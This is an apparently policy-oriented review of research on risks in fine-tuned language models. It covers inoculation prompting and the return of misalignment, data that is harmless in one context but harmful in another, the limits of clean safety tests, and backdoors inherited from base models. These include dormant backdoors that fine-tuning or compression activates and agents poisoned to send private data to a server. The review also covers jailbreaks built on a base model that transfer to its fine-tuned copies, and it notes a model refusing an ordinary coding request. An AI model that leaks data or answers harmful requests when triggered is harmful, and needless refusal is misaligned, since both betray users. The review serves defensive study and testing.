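Inoculation prompting is meant to let a developer train on flawed data without spreading the flaw. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, for example by telling the model it is malicious. The model should learn to link the behaviour to that instruction, and behave normally once the developer removes it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, reported that models trained this way on insecure code behaved well without a system prompt, but that misalignment returned when the system prompt called them evil. It also returned, to a lesser degree, when the prompt said only that the model writes secure code.

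The same thing happens in small open models. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, each on a different set of bad advice and with an inoculation prompt. On average, the copies gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. That prompt explicitly asks for malice, so the models may simply have been following instructions in some of those cases.

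Obedience to the system prompt can't explain misaligned answers when the prompt is harmless. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated copies of GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the system prompt told them to seek the truth. The original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code did not.

The team also used a dataset in which 90 examples, hidden among 3,000 harmless ones, matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. All 90 shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a question about the model's name included that instruction, copies trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers. With inoculation, seven of ten copies did so in at most 1% of answers. But restoring the inoculation prompt, which asked for unexpected characters in role-play, raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even a prompt forbidding unexpected characters could trigger this answer.

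The number of other prompts that act as triggers seems to depend on the random seed and on the wording of the inoculation prompt. One playful system prompt brought the persona back between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the copy, though the copies differed only in random seed. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

Fine-tuning each model on answers it had written itself, instead of answers from another model, reduced the problem in some models. So did including the reasoning that led to each answer in the training data. These experiments used confident wrong answers to trivia questions, and the cue was the exact inoculation prompt.

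| Change to the training data | Model | Misaligned before the change | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Model's own answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Model's own answers | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Reasoning included | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 3.1% |
| Reasoning included | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 17.0% |

Neither change helped Qwen3-32B. In DeepSeek-V3.1, most of the benefit in the reasoning experiment remained after the team deleted the reasoning text (6.3%), so the reasoning explains only part of it. The best result came from GPT-4.1 copies trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When a question came with similar classroom wording, copies trained on another model's code gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time, while copies trained on GPT-4.1's own code gave none.

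With newer versions of inoculation, fewer prompts trigger the unwanted behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues left the inoculation prompt off a small set of clean examples, paired those examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them often. In all six of their setups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted behaviour became rarer under prompts containing no request for it, but it still appeared when requested. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a specially trained label that users can't reproduce by typing ordinary text. This worked better than the other inoculation methods against cheating on coding tests, but typed descriptions of the cheating still brought it back in two models, and the method failed on two other tasks.

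### Good data in the wrong context

All of those experiments began with data that was harmful somewhere. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* that checking every training example isn't enough to avoid the problem. They fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025, on behaviour that was appropriate where it appeared, then asked the models questions from a related area where the same behaviour would be wrong.

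Farmers routinely select breeding animals by sex. After training on 1,000 examples of that kind, the models were far more likely to endorse choosing between people by sex.

| Appropriate in training | Harmful in the test | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of users' data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
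| Describing risky acts by animals or soldiers | Physical safety of people | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The wide range in the last row comes from the two Llama models, which already gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the safety questions before fine-tuning. They got worse by only about 6 points.

The privacy experiment resembles the hospital's situation. A copy trained on discharge summaries learns to give a patient's full history to the next doctor, as it should. The corresponding failure would be giving that history to an employer who asks for it.

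General safety tests missed the problem almost entirely, with none of the fine-tuned models exceeding a 2.0% misalignment rate on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment. General safety data didn't fix it either. In the privacy experiment, misalignment stayed high even after the team added 4,000 safe examples to the 1,000 training examples, yet 50 good examples about users' privacy returned the rate to its starting level. Putting a few such examples in the prompt also worked in nearly every case, while a general instruction to pay attention to context gave mixed results. Fixes that use a small number of examples therefore depend on knowing which context will produce misalignment.

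Bakman and colleagues attribute the transfer to how the models represent prompts. If fine-tuning changes a table of weights from W to W + ΔW, the output for a prompt with activations h changes by hΔW. Outputs for two prompts with similar activations therefore change in similar ways, even if one prompt concerns cattle and the other job applicants. When the team subtracted the average activations of the test questions during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most settings, which is decent evidence that the similarity helps cause the failure.

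The percentages show what can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in practice, because a language model wrote each test question to match a training example and another made the questions more difficult. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when the team reworded the questions. They also found it in Dolly, the public instruction collection from the fine-tuning experiments in the previous section. They picked out 391 Dolly examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more willing to choose between job applicants by age, disability or religion than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

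### How common emergent misalignment is

Most models that learn to write insecure code don't become broadly misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, each twice with different random seeds. With both seeds, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly more misaligned than copies trained on secure code. Three others did with only one seed. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o and tended to be stronger in larger models.

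Stopping training early helped because, in most of the affected runs, the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment had, on average, 93% of the coding skill, and in five of the seven affected runs it had at least 90%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers instead lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

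These results are somewhat reassuring about insecure code, but less so about other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this while keeping 90% of the task skill. Their test questions deal with harm and safety, so some of the misalignment is probably the trained behaviour itself rather than a spread to new subjects. Kwon and colleagues' results with a 7-billion-parameter model suggest that small models can also become misaligned when trained on bad advice.

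The count of 2 in 12 also leaves out most of the context-dependent failures that Dubiński and colleagues were looking for. Schreiber and Goldstein had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings with no coding cue, so their test would have missed a model that was harmful only inside a code template. They also tried adversarial prompts on two early-stopped models. Under these prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as its copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version. Early stopping may therefore have removed the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

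### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the hospital runs the standard eight questions 100 times each and finds no harmful answers. Someone concludes that the copy is safe to deploy. Written out, the argument is:

1. The copy gave no harmful answers in 800 attempts.
2. That is enough attempts to rule out any failure rate that matters.
3. The questions covered the relevant harms, and the judge recognised harmful answers.
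4. The hospital will use the copy in contexts like those in the test.
5. The version it deploys will be the version it tested.
6. Therefore the copy is safe to deploy.

Whether 800 attempts are enough is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the copy's true failure rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

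(1 − p)⁸⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/800) ≈ 0.37%

When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a rough upper bound on the failure rate. The clean test is therefore evidence against a failure rate above roughly 0.4%. Whether 0.4% is acceptable depends on the harm and the volume of use. Chinese models help Airbnb handle 80,000 exchanges a day, and a service with that volume could have about 300 failures a day and still be within the bound. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 answers without a failure.

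Even the 0.4% applies only to the test's mix of eight questions in one setting. For any single question, 100 clean answers give an upper bound of about 3%. The eight questions were also not a random sample of what users might ask. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley and colleagues chose them after seeing which gave interesting results, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance produced misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 20% for the eight. Even if the eight had been a random sample, finding no problem with any of them would mean that up to 31% of users' questions could still cause problems.

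If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the bound doubles to about 0.75%. Domingues and colleagues also warn that two copies with the same overall rate can fail in different ways. One might flatter its users while the other helps with dangerous requests. Their benchmark therefore scores eight kinds of behaviour separately, with about 400 questions for each.

The argument's weakest assumption is that test contexts match deployment contexts. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code would give almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to write them in a code template. Asking more questions in the chat window would not reveal those failures.

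Testing on a sample of real prompts helps, but it can still miss failures that occur only in a rare format. Suppose 1% of the hospital's prompts arrive in a format that makes the copy fail 22.3% of the time, and the copy never fails otherwise. The overall failure rate is then 0.223%, and a random sample of 800 real prompts has about a 17% chance of containing no failures.

The last assumption is easier to check. It fails if, after testing, the hospital compresses the copy, changes its system prompt or connects it to new tools.

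### Tests built from a copy's own data

Unlike the designers of a public benchmark, the hospital knows what its copy was trained on. It can list the document types, templates, system prompts, languages and subjects in the training data, then test the same requests in each of those settings. Testing both the copy and the base model, in these settings and in plain chat, gives the four rates needed to measure the effect of context.

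Spreading a fixed number of questions over more contexts can make a test much more useful. If the hospital divides its 800 attempts among 20 contexts, each gets 40. A clean result gives an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate in each context, far looser than 0.4%. But if one of the 20 contexts triggers failures 22.3% of the time, the chance of missing it is about 4 in 100,000, whereas 800 attempts in plain chat would certainly have missed it.

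There is good evidence that a copy's training data can help predict which prompts will draw harmful answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or bad advice. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This correlation would probably be weaker for individual prompts, because the team averaged results in small groups and reported the best layer of each model.

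Whether a failure appears can depend on format as well as subject. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same. Emergent misalignment on the standard chat-form questions fell by an average of 52.5% when the training data was in code form. A hospital that trains a model on structured records should therefore test it with structured records.

Similarity in wording is a less reliable guide to which contexts will trigger a failure than similarity in the model's activations. Kwon and colleagues tested both as predictors of which system prompts would bring back suppressed misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B. The misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.67 with similarity between the prompts' texts and 0.89 with similarity between the model's activations just before it answered. In a second experiment, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital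 letters, text similarity was no help (−0.24), but activation similarity still predicted the behaviour well (0.90). An organisation with access to its copy's weights could rank thousands of candidate contexts by activation similarity and test the closest ones first. This might also reveal related areas that the training data never mentions, such as the privacy questions in Bakman and colleagues' experiment.

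Automated searches can work without access to the weights. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF, which describes the prompts in a training dataset by simple features, such as a restricted answer format or a scientific subject. A language model writes new prompts that combine several features, a judge scores the answers, and the search concentrates on features that led to failures. Using features from one open dataset, the tool found misplaced behaviour in commercial models whose training data is secret. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. Most of the failures didn't depend on exact wording, since the models still failed nearly as often when the team rephrased the prompts.

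Reading the training data is a poor substitute for testing the fine-tuned copy. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading language models to predict from a sample of training data whether fine-tuning would cause a particular kind of misbehaviour. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A purpose-built method reached 0.80, which is good enough for deciding what to test first but not for skipping the test.

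Tests built from a copy's own data will still miss rare failures. With 40 attempts per context, the hospital would have an 85% chance of seeing no failures in a context where the model fails 0.41% of the time. That is the failure rate that remained in GPT-4o after 10,000 harmless examples. The hospital also can't build tests from data it has never seen, including whatever the base model's developer used and, if it started from somebody else's copy, that person's fine-tuning set.

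## Backdoors passed on by the shared model

The base model could also contain a backdoor planted through training data that the hospital has never seen. Fine-tuning on clean hospital records won't necessarily protect the copy, because the records contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour attached to it, so they don't directly train the copy to ignore the trigger. An attacker chose this trigger and knows how to use it, whereas the cues in the previous section arose by accident.

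### Erased, surviving or activated

Clean fine-tuning can erase a backdoor, leave it working, or activate one that did nothing before. To tell which has happened, testers compare the attack success rate with the trigger present before and after fine-tuning. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each backdoor was meant to make CLIP put any image containing the trigger into a category the attacker chose. The team then trained an adapter on Caltech101, a set of labelled photographs not used to plant the backdoors.

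| Backdoor | Success before fine-tuning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.2% | 4.5% |
| Blended | 99.96% | 28.7% |
| BadCLIP | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Dormant Backdoor | 0.1% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly erased BadNets and weakened Blended, while BadCLIP survived. Dormant Backdoor hardly worked until the customer fine-tuned the model.

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning already works in the base model, so inspecting that model can reveal it. A dormant backdoor is much harder to find there. All seven published detectors tested caught BadNets and three caught BadCLIP, but none caught Dormant Backdoor. The researchers attribute this to the detectors searching for a trigger that already works. The fine-tuning was light, at 16 images per category, but in a related test the attack still succeeded 96.5% of the time after full fine-tuning.

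### From BadPre to activation by fine-tuning

In 2021, Kangjie Chen and colleagues published BadPre, an attack on BERT, an early language model from Google. They planted backdoors without knowing what customers would use the model for, and the triggers still worked in copies fine-tuned for various tasks. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could also persist through safety training. The same year, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller proposed further fine-tuning on a small clean dataset as a defence in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. These positions are compatible because further training removes only some backdoors.

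The idea of dormant backdoors came from research on image models, where Yuanshun Yao and colleagues described an early version in 2019. In *Watch Your Steps* (2026), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues applied it to language models. They altered small models (Phi-2 and two sizes of Llama 3.2, none above 3 billion parameters) to behave normally until someone fine-tuned them.

The attacker sets the model's weights so that it behaves well when released, but many small changes to the weights would produce the planted behaviour. The customer's fine-tuning then makes one of those changes. After that, the behaviour needs no trigger phrase, and any user can encounter it.

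In one experiment, the planted behaviour was answering harmful requests. The table compares the ordinary Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the altered version.

| Customer's training data | Harmful requests answered, ordinary model | Harmful requests answered, altered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 22.5% | 92.1% |
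| OpenMathInstruct (maths) | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (coding instructions) | 42.7% | 89.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the altered model looked slightly safer than the ordinary one. After fine-tuning on PubMedQA, the closest of these datasets to the hospital's data, it answered 92.1% of harmful requests. A hospital that saw this in its own copy might blame its training data, because ordinary fine-tuning also makes models refuse fewer harmful requests. The hospital could check by fine-tuning a base model from a more trusted source on the same data and comparing the two copies.

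The effect depends heavily on how the customer trains. In another experiment, the altered models inserted the name McDonald into their answers. Llama-3.2-1B did so in 43.6% of answers after full fine-tuning on PubMedQA, but in only 8.8% after training with a LoRA adapter. On CodeAlpaca, the rates were 12.7% with full fine-tuning and 0.2% with LoRA. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth also removed most of the effect. Given these numbers, Gloaguen and colleagues overstate the attack's robustness when they call it robust to the customer's choices. It seems robust to longer training, though, since the name still appeared in 31.1% of answers after 10,000 steps on PubMedQA.

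### Two customers of one compromised model

*All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, October 2026) presents an attack that activates when a customer compresses a model, prunes it (removes some of its weights) or merges it with another model. Across four models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, the planted behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 tests. In one version, the altered Llama-3.1-8B answered 6% of harmful requests at full precision and between 11% and 96% after compression to 4 bits, depending on the format.

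The team also tested the attack with fine-tuning, although it wasn't designed to respond to fine-tuning. As a harmless test behaviour, they used a Llama-3.1-8B altered to answer in Chinese, once activated, whenever a prompt contained a certain three-word phrase. They made two copies from it by full fine-tuning, one on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and one on CodeAlpaca. The table shows how often the phrase triggered a Chinese answer.

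| Training steps | WikiText copy | CodeAlpaca copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 5% |
| 200 | 94% | 14% |
| 400 | 95% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 88% | 0% |

Suppose the law firm fine-tunes this model on prose and the software company fine-tunes it on code. The law firm's copy could end up with a working backdoor and the software company's with none, although neither company did anything wrong. A clean test of the software company's copy wouldn't show that the law firm's copy is safe. A clean test of the base model wouldn't help either company, because the phrase didn't work there.

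The software company still shouldn't assume that it has removed the backdoor. If it had stopped training at 200 steps, the phrase would have worked 14% of the time. Its copy might also respond differently to later training on prose or to compression, and the experiment didn't test either. So if the law firm finds the backdoor, the software company has good reason to replace the base model, even if its own tests don't detect it.

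Zhan and colleagues do not establish why the two datasets had such different effects. CodeAlpaca may work against answering in Chinese because it trains the model to answer instructions directly in English, whereas WikiText contains no instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why training on Alpaca didn't activate their advertising behaviour. But both explanations were made after the fact, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a customer's dataset whether it will activate a hidden behaviour.

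### Backdoors in agents

A backdoor could harm the software company more than the law firm, because the software company's copy can run commands. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The backdoors were meant to make an agent send private information to an outside server when it read text containing a trigger. The team then fine-tuned the compromised models on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would.

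The backdoors survived further training on clean data. On τ-Bench, where the agents handled requests from an airline's customers, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after training on as many as 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, it succeeded every time. The clean WebArena data came from the same collection that the team had used to plant the backdoor, with the poisoned examples removed, so it should have been about as effective at removing the backdoor as clean data can be. The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, which would have reassured anyone who tested only performance.

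The team made these backdoors strong by poisoning half of the original training examples for τ-Bench and a quarter of those for WebArena. An attacker who publishes the base model can do this, since they can train it on anything, but an outsider who slips a few documents into somebody else's data can't. The paper charts these results for Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it example answers, didn't remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took a model with a 5% poisoning rate and rewarded it for completing clean retail tasks. After three passes, its completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the model was never penalised for leaking data. Even if it had, an agent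 that leaked a customer's details and then finished the task would have earned the full reward.

The team also tried a detector called Watch the Weights. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions in which the weights changed. It then records how strongly the model's activations line up with those directions on a set of normal tasks, and flags any later task where the alignment falls outside the recorded range.

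The detector caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. If one task in 1,000 contained the trigger, the τ-Bench version would raise about 970 alarms per 1,000 tasks, and only one would be correct. The WebArena version flagged every task, so its alarms did not help distinguish triggered tasks from harmless ones.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the examples that defined "normal". For τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool-use conversations, so legitimate airline requests looked strange. A customer with representative examples might get fewer false alarms. But for WebArena, the team used 10,000 examples recorded in the same simulated websites, and the detector still flagged every harmless task. A close enough match may therefore be hard to achieve.

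An inherited backdoor also causes problems for any method that subtracts one set of weights from another. If the customer's only reference is the compromised base model, both sets of weights contain the backdoor, so much of it will cancel out. The difference mostly shows what the customer's own clean training changed.

### Backdoors in medical images

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, November 2026) tested dormant backdoors in vision encoders, which turn images into activations that another program can use for a task such as diagnosis. After fine-tuning of the whole model on clean data, the trigger worked up to 97% of the time.

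One test used microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The customer fine-tuned its copy on slides from three hospitals, and the team then tested it on slides from a fourth. With ResNet-50, a widely used encoder, the copy labelled 91.9% of slides "no tumour" when the trigger was present, but that figure includes slides that really had no tumour. A better measure is how often the trigger changed a correct answer to "no tumour" among slides that did show a tumour, which was 71.8% of cases.

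The attacker had to anticipate the customer's task. In a test with photographs of house numbers, the trigger changed 45.2% of answers when the customer also trained on house numbers, but only 0.04% when the customer trained on handwritten digits, even though the ten possible answers were the same. Li, Wang and colleagues reported a successful attack that didn't require knowing the customer's task, but they used CLIP and much lighter fine-tuning. It remains doubtful that an attacker can hide a backdoor that activates for any customer, however thoroughly that customer retrains the model.

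### Checking where the model came from

A provenance check establishes who published a model and whether anyone has altered it since. The simplest form uses a checksum, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the code. In the attacks by Zhan, Gloaguen and their colleagues, the attacker alters an existing model and publishes the result. A hospital that downloads Llama directly from Meta and compares the checksum avoids any altered version passed off as the original.

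A provenance check can't help if the original developer planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. It also can't clear a model that somebody openly presents as their own improved version of Llama, since its weights are supposed to differ from the original's. None of these studies tested provenance checks, so the case for them rests on reasoning, but they take little effort. Records of which base model each product contains, like the bill of materials that the House chairmen want, would also let customers find the affected copies once somebody discovers a backdoor.

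### Testing the finished copy

Ordinary testing after fine-tuning works well against planted behaviour that needs no trigger phrase, such as the hospital's copy advertising restaurants or answering most harmful requests. Gloaguen and colleagues found that such behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so customers can look for it early. They also suggest compressing the base model or adding small random changes to its weights, since either may bring out the behaviour before the customer pays for fine-tuning.

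A trigger phrase makes testing much harder, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases. The law firm could test its copy for years without typing the right one, even though the phrase works about 90% of the time.

Some backdoors leave other signs, such as lower test scores. The version of Llama-3.1-8B that answered in Chinese scored 47.6% on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 63.4% for Meta's original. But a customer would need the original's score to notice the drop, and a publisher could explain it as a trade-off for some improvement elsewhere. The altered version of Qwen3-4B lost only about 6 points.

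Newer detectors try to find hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a harmless reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations, then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. Large differences suggest that a prompt is close to a trigger. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, one of the developers agreed that the method finds most hidden behaviours but also raises many false alarms. The developer added that the flagged prompts are often near a trigger without setting it off, so they could still help a tester find the trigger.

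The method needs a reference model that doesn't have the same backdoor. If somebody added the backdoor to Llama and republished it, Meta's original would work. If the backdoor was already in the original, the customer would need a model from another family.

### More clean training

Further training on clean data removes some backdoors, but customers can't tell in advance which kind they have. Cui, Han and colleagues tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). They planted backdoors that made the models refuse to answer when a trigger appeared, then trained the models on clean examples of the same task, judging whether film reviews were positive. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in Llama-3.2-1B, and from 46% to 0% in the largest.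 The success rate of a backdoor designed to persist stayed at 100% in all three.

Clean training weakens a backdoor when its weight changes conflict with those that support the backdoor. In the smallest model, the changes that would improve the clean task had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with those that would strengthen the ordinary backdoor, and 0.60 with those that would strengthen the persistent one. Improving the model on the clean task therefore tended to maintain the persistent backdoor. Conflict between weight changes can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary backdoor weakened even though its similarity was positive.

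The persistent backdoor's success rate dropped to 67%, well below the paper's headline figure of over 99%, when the team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths and code alone. It stayed at 100% when they mixed in clean film reviews. Developers often mix in data like this to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task, but here it preserved the backdoor along with the skill.

Further training can also weaken a repair. Jin and colleagues pruned a fine-tuned encoder that sorted satellite images, which cut the attack success rate from 87% to 20% but lowered accuracy from about 93% to 62%. More clean training restored accuracy to 92% but raised the attack success rate to 48%. Another repair method brought the attack success rate below 4%, but it climbed as high as 47% after further clean training. A customer should therefore repeat the test after each later round of training, even if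 the first repair seemed to work.

One of the seven defences in that study, CLIP-Inspector, succeeded. It flagged all five compromised models and reduced the attack success rate to 2.2% while keeping accuracy at 95%, but it works only on CLIP models. Specialised defences may therefore be more promising than general ones, although no equivalent has yet worked as well on the language models in these studies.

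Adding clean training data doesn't reliably stop a poisoning attack. When Boisvert and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples into about 4,000 clean ones for τ-Bench, the attack on the resulting agent succeeded 97.1% of the time. With only 40 poisoned examples, it never succeeded.

In principle, clean examples could help the attacker by providing a contrast. Suppose someone adds records to the hospital's training data in which a certain phrase always comes with a dangerous dose. A model trained only on those records is unlikely to learn to connect the dose with the phrase. Adding similar records with correct doses and no phrase makes the phrase the best predictor of the dose. The hospital therefore can't count on thousands of good records to outweigh a few bad ones, and has to find and remove the bad ones before training.

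## Attacks carried from the base model to its copies

Unlike a backdoor, an ordinary jailbreak doesn't require anyone to tamper with the model or its training data. An attacker can prepare one on the public base model and then try it on the hospital's copy. In December 2025, Tan and colleagues published a large test of how often this works.

### Measuring transfer

The team scored each attack by its transfer success rate:

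transfer success rate = prompts that succeed on both the model they were made for and the target ÷ all prompts made

Suppose the attacker uses the base model to develop 100 attack prompts. Of these, 45 break the base model, 30 break the hospital's copy and 24 break both, so the transfer success rate is 24%. The six prompts that break only the copy don't count because they exploit a weakness that the attacker didn't find in the base model.

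The transfer success rate depends on how well the attack works on the base model and on how many of its successes carry over. In the example, 24 of the 45 working prompts carried over, or 53%. An attack that succeeds on the base model 45% of the time can't have a transfer success rate above 45%, even if every working prompt also works on the copy.

### Forty copies of eight base models

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used five datasets for each model: two of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), two of coding tasks (CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol) and one of school maths (GSM8K). They used full fine-tuning but made only one pass through the data.

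In this no-box test, the attacker has the base model's weights but never sees the target, its training data or its replies. Each attack started from 100 harmful requests in AdvBench, and a judge model classified the answers as harmful or not.

The standard attack, GCG, uses a model's weights to search for extra text that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The team ran it on each base model and tried the resulting prompts on the copies. They also ran it directly on the copies, as an attacker who had stolen their weights could. The table shows averages over the five copies of each base model.

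| Base model | Standard attack made on the base model | Standard attack made on the copy | Share of direct rate kept | Targeted attack made on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 51% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 32% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 36% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 39% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 37% | 71.0% |
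| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 51% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 38% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 56% | 85.6% |

With the standard attack, an attacker who had only the base model succeeded a third to a little over half as often as one who had the copy. The copies were about as easy to break as their base models, so fine-tuning had mostly changed which prompts worked. The attack succeeded 45% of the time when run directly on Llama-2-7B and 47.4% of the time when run directly on its copies, and the difference was under 6 points in all eight model families.

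The last column shows the team's own attack, Probe-Guided Projection. It uses the base model's activations to predict which prompts will also work on copies, and favours those. To learn what transfers, the attacker needs practice copies, made by fine-tuning the base model on other data. In the experiment, these were four other copies trained with the same recipe as the target. A real attacker couldn't count on such a close match, but this may not matter much, because changing the target's learning rate, number of training passes or prompt format (73% instead of 69% with a different format) had little effect.

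Much of the improvement comes from the targeted attack being stronger against the base model. On Llama-2-7B, the standard attack broke the base model 45% of the time and the targeted one 87%. The share of working prompts that carried over rose less, from 54% to 80%. Another test suggests that predicting transfer accounts for only part of the advantage. When the team gave the prediction a quarter of its usual weight, the success rate on one Alpaca copy fell from 66% to 56%, still twice the standard attack's rate on that copy.

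The judge may also have overcounted successful attacks somewhat. Two people read 50 answers from one copy that the judge had marked as successful, and found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 complied with the request but were vague or incomplete. Counting only the 37 would lower that copy's success rate from 69% to about 51%.

A login page gives the hospital only limited protection, because the targeted attack often works without querying the copy. Its success rate against the Llama-2-7B copies was 66–78% without queries and 75–85% with them. Two established attacks that rely on queries alone succeeded at most 5% of the time, so knowing the base model helped the attacker far more than access to the copy. The login page still helps somewhat, because someone has to get the prompt to the copy, and the experiment assumes that they can.

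### Adapters, further training and compression

Tan and colleagues tested whether several different ways of making or running a copy would stop attacks from transferring to it. They used copies fine-tuned on Alpaca.

The targeted attack succeeded 66–85% of the time on copies fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. In every model family, the rate was the same as with full fine-tuning or up to 4 points higher. This is expected, because LoRA changes the model less. These adapters added only about 0.06% as many weights as the model already had. But each rate comes from 100 prompts, so differences of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance.

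Compression to 8 or 4 bits made no consistent difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer, helped a little when the team applied it after fine-tuning, lowering the rate by 5 to 13 points, to between 54% and 76%. The reward was for generally preferred answers, so the result doesn't show what further training aimed at these attacks would achieve.

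Model size made some difference. Copies of three models with 1.1 to 3 billion parameters gave rates of 58–85%. Copies of Llama-3-70B gave 52–58%, compared with 68–81% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter copies all used adapters, which should favour the attacker, so full fine-tuning at that size might reduce transfer further. The study included no model released after 2024 and none near the size of the largest open models of 2026.

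An attacker might also start from a sibling copy, for example by using a leaked copy of the law firm's model to attack the hospital's. Tan and colleagues tried every pairing of the five Llama-2-7B copies and found moderate transfer to all of them. They tested siblings for only that base model.

### Why a prompt can survive fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues attribute the transfer of jailbreaks to fine-tuning leaving the base model's internal representations largely intact. A jailbreak works by moving the model's activations away from the region where it refuses. If the copy arranges its activations in much the same way, the same text will move them to much the same place.

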